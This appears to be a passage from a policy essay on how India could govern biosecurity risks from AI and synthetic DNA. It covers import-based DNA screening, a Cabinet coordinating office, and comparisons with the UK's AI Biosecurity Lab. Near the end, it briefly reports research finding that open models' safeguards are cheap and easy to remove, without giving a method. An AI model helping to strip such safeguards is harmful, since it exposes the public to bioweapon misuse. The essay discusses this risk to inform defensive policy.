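India could start on every row without waiting for Parliament. DBT could tell biosafety committees to use the export list's note on dangerous genetic changes, and funders could require grant holders to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. These steps would cover much of the country's riskiest legitimate research, because public institutes do a lot of it.

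Conditions on public funding would miss people who don't take public money. Stretching existing powers to reach them is risky, because a biological testing rule with a doubtful legal basis might not survive a challenge. In March 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued an advisory telling platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups objected, and lawyers questioned whether the ministry had the power to require this. The ministry dropped the permission requirement about two weeks later.

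The Rules 1989 have a similar limit. The environment ministry can amend them, but they have to stay within the Environment (Protection) Act, which deals with the environment and hazardous substances, and a sequence on a laptop is not a substance. The ministry could argue that it needs to control designs to control organisms. That argument might work against a company that plans to build what it designs, but it would be much weaker against a software company that never handles biological material.

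India could regulate most of its synthetic DNA through import rules, since most of it comes from abroad. The Foreign Trade (Development and Regulation) Act, 1992, lets the central government set conditions on imports, so the commerce ministry could require each shipment to carry proof that the manufacturer screened the sequence and the distributor verified the buyer. Customs officers couldn't identify the DNA themselves, but they could check the certificate, and auditors could later compare certificates with the manufacturers' records. Trusted laboratories would need a fast route so that their parcels don't spoil during these checks. The rule wouldn't cover DNA made in India, so a new Act would eventually be better.

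Responsibility for hazardous data could go to the proposed National BioData Council instead of the data centre. But The Tribune's *NITI Aayog proposes six National BioMissions, Rs 50,000-crore BioEconomy growth fund* describes the council as part of a plan to speed up the biotechnology industry, so the council would need security experts and an explicit duty to consider misuse.

Surveillance depends more on the states. The central government made tuberculosis a notifiable disease in 2012 by executive order, but for years afterward many private doctors still didn't report their cases. An order to report unexplained illness would face the same problem. States that have adopted the Clinical Establishments Act of 2010 could make reporting a condition of a hospital's registration, which would give owners more reason to comply. Other states could use their own public health laws.

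A new Act could therefore be quite short. It would need to cover DNA sellers, tests for the most dangerous models and design tools, review of a narrow class of computer-based research, and the sharing of warnings. Parliament could pass it under its power to implement treaties, in this case the Biological Weapons Convention. A short Act would be easier to pass than one that replaced every law on biology.

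### One authority or a coordinating office?

The case for a single authority is that no ministry now takes responsibility for some problems. One regulator could follow a project from the design file through the DNA order to the laboratory, and the public would know whom to blame if it missed something. It could also bring together the few people who understand both biology and security. It would take oversight away from the Department of Biotechnology, which promotes the industry it helps regulate.

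Australia is a good example of strong border protection under a modern law, but it hasn't put all of biosecurity under one body. Its Biosecurity Act, passed in 2015 to replace a quarantine law from 1908, mostly deals with pests and diseases that arrive from abroad. The agriculture department runs much of it, while health officials handle human disease. A different regulator oversees genetic engineering, and another law controls laboratories that hold the most dangerous microbes and toxins.

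China has gone further towards a single law. Its Biosecurity Law, which took effect in 2021, treats biotechnology and genetic data as matters of national security and centralises control over research and transfers of material, according to Next IAS. The law covers epidemics, laboratories, genetic resources, invasive species and bioterrorism. China's national security leadership sets the direction, and a coordination body brings together the ministries that do the daily work, so there is no single regulator. India could copy the law's breadth, but not easily its central control, because Indian states run the hospitals and police.

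The United Kingdom relies on a strategy and a strong centre of government. Its 2023 Biological Security Strategy aims to make the country resilient to biological threats by 2030. The foreword to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* (2025) is by the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across departments. The government publishes a progress report each year. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026), for example, records the opening of a Moderna vaccine factory and new money for laboratories. Ministers assess their own work in these reports, but Parliament can use them to check regularly whether the government has kept its promises.

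India has already tried and failed to create a single biotechnology regulator. In 2013 the government introduced the Biotechnology Regulatory Authority of India Bill, which would have set up an authority to regulate research, imports, manufacture and environmental release for modern biotechnology, with a special tribunal to hear appeals. The bill became part of the long dispute over genetically modified crops. Opponents thought it would make approvals too easy and give the science ministry too much influence and the states too little. The bill lapsed when the lower house was dissolved in 2014.

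That bill's failure shows how a broad bill can attract opponents, though it doesn't prove that Parliament would reject a biosecurity law, because the bill was about the safety of biotechnology products. If a new bill covered modified crops, laboratories, hospitals and AI, anyone who disliked one part would have a reason to block the whole bill. Farmers' groups that want stricter rules on seeds and companies that want faster drug approvals could both end up opposing a bill that also covers DNA screening.

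A single authority would need to take powers from ministries that would fight to keep them. This would take years, and officials might put off simple improvements in the meantime because the new body was supposed to handle them. Responding to an outbreak would still require hospitals, police and state governments, none of which would work for the authority.

A coordinating office would be faster to set up, since the Cabinet could create one by executive order. India already has a similar body for chemical weapons, the National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which handles declarations and inspections while other ministries keep their own regulatory jobs. It sits in the Cabinet Secretariat, which supports the Cabinet and coordinates ministries. A biosecurity office there could work closely with the Cabinet Secretary, who leads the committee that manages national crises. Placing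 it under the home ministry or the National Security Council Secretariat would bring it closer to the intelligence agencies, but scientists and doctors might be less willing to report mistakes to it.

Coordinating offices often have little power beyond calling meetings. India's would need its own staff and budget, a right to written answers from ministries within a fixed time, and authority to decide who leads the response when an outbreak might be deliberate. It should also run unannounced exercises and publish a yearly report listing any ministry that missed a deadline.

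Because the office wouldn't remove DBT's conflict of interest, the national panel on dual-use research should report to the Cabinet Secretariat and include members who don't depend on DBT for grants. DBT could continue to oversee ordinary laboratory safety, where that conflict does less harm.

A coordinating office is therefore the better choice for now. If it pressed ministries for answers for three years and they still left dangerous gaps, it would have the evidence to justify a regulator with a clearly defined job. Starting with a regulator would mean guessing which powers it needed and then waiting for Parliament to approve them.

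### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which it calls the world's first organisation dedicated to AI and biosecurity. The lab will use advanced AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid (2026) sees a pattern of Britain building AI institutions outside its existing departments.

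The UK government is providing £100 million for an AI biosecurity lab. OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised up to £200 million, which Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* describes as credits for using their models. According to the official announcement, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the two companies will also give the lab trusted access to powerful models, and Anthropic will provide technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will collaborate on research.

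The lab won't regulate anybody. Britain's AI Security Institute, which is getting another £120 million, tests models. Other agencies handle disease and laboratories. A country that copied only the lab would get better tools for finding and treating disease but would still have no one checking DNA orders.

India would struggle to justify the full price. At recent exchange rates, £100 million is more than the ₹1,000 crore (10 billion rupees) that the entire IndiaAI Mission received for 2026–27. Britain is also putting a billion pounds into laboratories through the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*. But India could copy some of the cheaper parts:

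- It could ask AI companies for credits and trusted access for a small group of Indian biologists. The companies want Indian customers, and free use of a model costs them less than cash.
- It could run a prize competition. UK Defence Innovation's *Defending against biological threats* offered up to £2 million for new ways to detect, prevent and respond to biological risks. An Indian version could ask for a cheap way to choose which hospital samples to sequence.
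- It could connect a small AI team to the five metagenomic hubs and the wastewater network that it already has, which would give the team real data without a new building.

Company credits can be used only on the donor's own models, and an institution that relies on them may hesitate to criticise the donor. Britain reduces this risk by keeping the lab separate from the institute that tests models. If India gave both jobs to its small Safety Institute, the government should fund the testing entirely with public money and publicly disclose any help that companies provide.

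### Should the money go to natural disease instead?

Tuberculosis kills roughly 300,000 people in India each year, while nobody has died in a known AI-enabled biological attack. A health minister with a limited budget could reasonably ask why any of it should go to biosecurity.

Whether a screening programme is worth funding depends on how likely an engineered epidemic is, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an engineered epidemic that would kill five million Indians. That is an average of 5,000 deaths a year, far fewer than tuberculosis causes. But a screening programme that cost ₹20 crore a year and cut the chance by a tenth would save an average of 500 lives a year at ₹4 lakh (400,000 rupees) each, which would be money well spent. If the true chance were one in 100,000, the cost per life would rise to ₹4 crore, and the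 money would probably be better spent on tuberculosis drugs. Nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth.

Much of the spending doesn't force this choice, because it helps against both natural and deliberate outbreaks. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that the main defence against biological risks from AI is the ability to stop pandemics of viruses we already know. If that is right, most new money should go to ordinary surveillance, testing and treatment. Measures that serve only biosecurity, such as new grant conditions and an entry on the export list, are among the cheapest. The objection is strongest against expensive projects built around AI, and India should be slow to fund those until the basic work is in place.

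### Would new rules slow honest science?

Requiring virologists to explain how someone might misuse their results would slow research to some extent. The form takes time to fill in, and a bad committee could delay the work for months. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) raises the same concern about RAND's plan to limit access to some biological data, since open data has helped produce many recent medical advances.

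Guerra replies in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that governments should manage access without imposing blanket bans. They would define who counts as a legitimate user and give those people the best tools and data. Scientists already accept this for many human genome collections, where they apply for access and agree to protect privacy. The idea is sound as long as the test of who qualifies doesn't exclude careful researchers at small colleges.

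The rules should therefore cover only a short list of dangerous kinds of experiment, which would leave most biologists with nothing new to do. Committees should have to decide by a fixed date and give reasons when they refuse, and researchers should be able to appeal. The office should publish how long decisions take, because officials who are blamed only for approving something dangerous will tend to delay everything.

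Indian scientists also lose time under the present arrangement because foreign companies restrict biological uses of their strongest models. In August 2026, Anthropic said it wasn't offering protein design for general use in its most capable model, according to Axios. A trusted, well-run Indian system for verifying researchers could help them gain access to restricted features, which might speed up some work.

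### What if the most capable models are foreign?

India has little control over foreign AI models, especially open ones. Guerra's team tested several open models and found them roughly as capable as leading commercial models. RAND reports that the team also found the open models' safeguards cheap and easy to remove. An Indian law requiring those safeguards would do little to stop someone from removing them from a copy on a private computer.

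This is a good reason not to build the whole policy around AI models. Indian distributors can check DNA buyers, and Indian hospitals can report unexplained illness, without help from a foreign AI company.

India also has some influence abroad, partly because AI companies want Indian customers. RAND finds that several of its nine measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone, so the US government has a reason to want India's help with screening and warnings. In return, India could ask for early access to models and for alerts when a company sees a serious threat involving someone in India.

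The Hindustan Times article suggests that India take three proposals to the 2027 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention: a common minimum standard, help for poorer countries to meet it, and mutual recognition of trusted assessments. Other governments will be more likely to listen if Indian distributors already meet the standard. A few dozen willing countries could also adopt the standard without needing every member of the treaty to agree.
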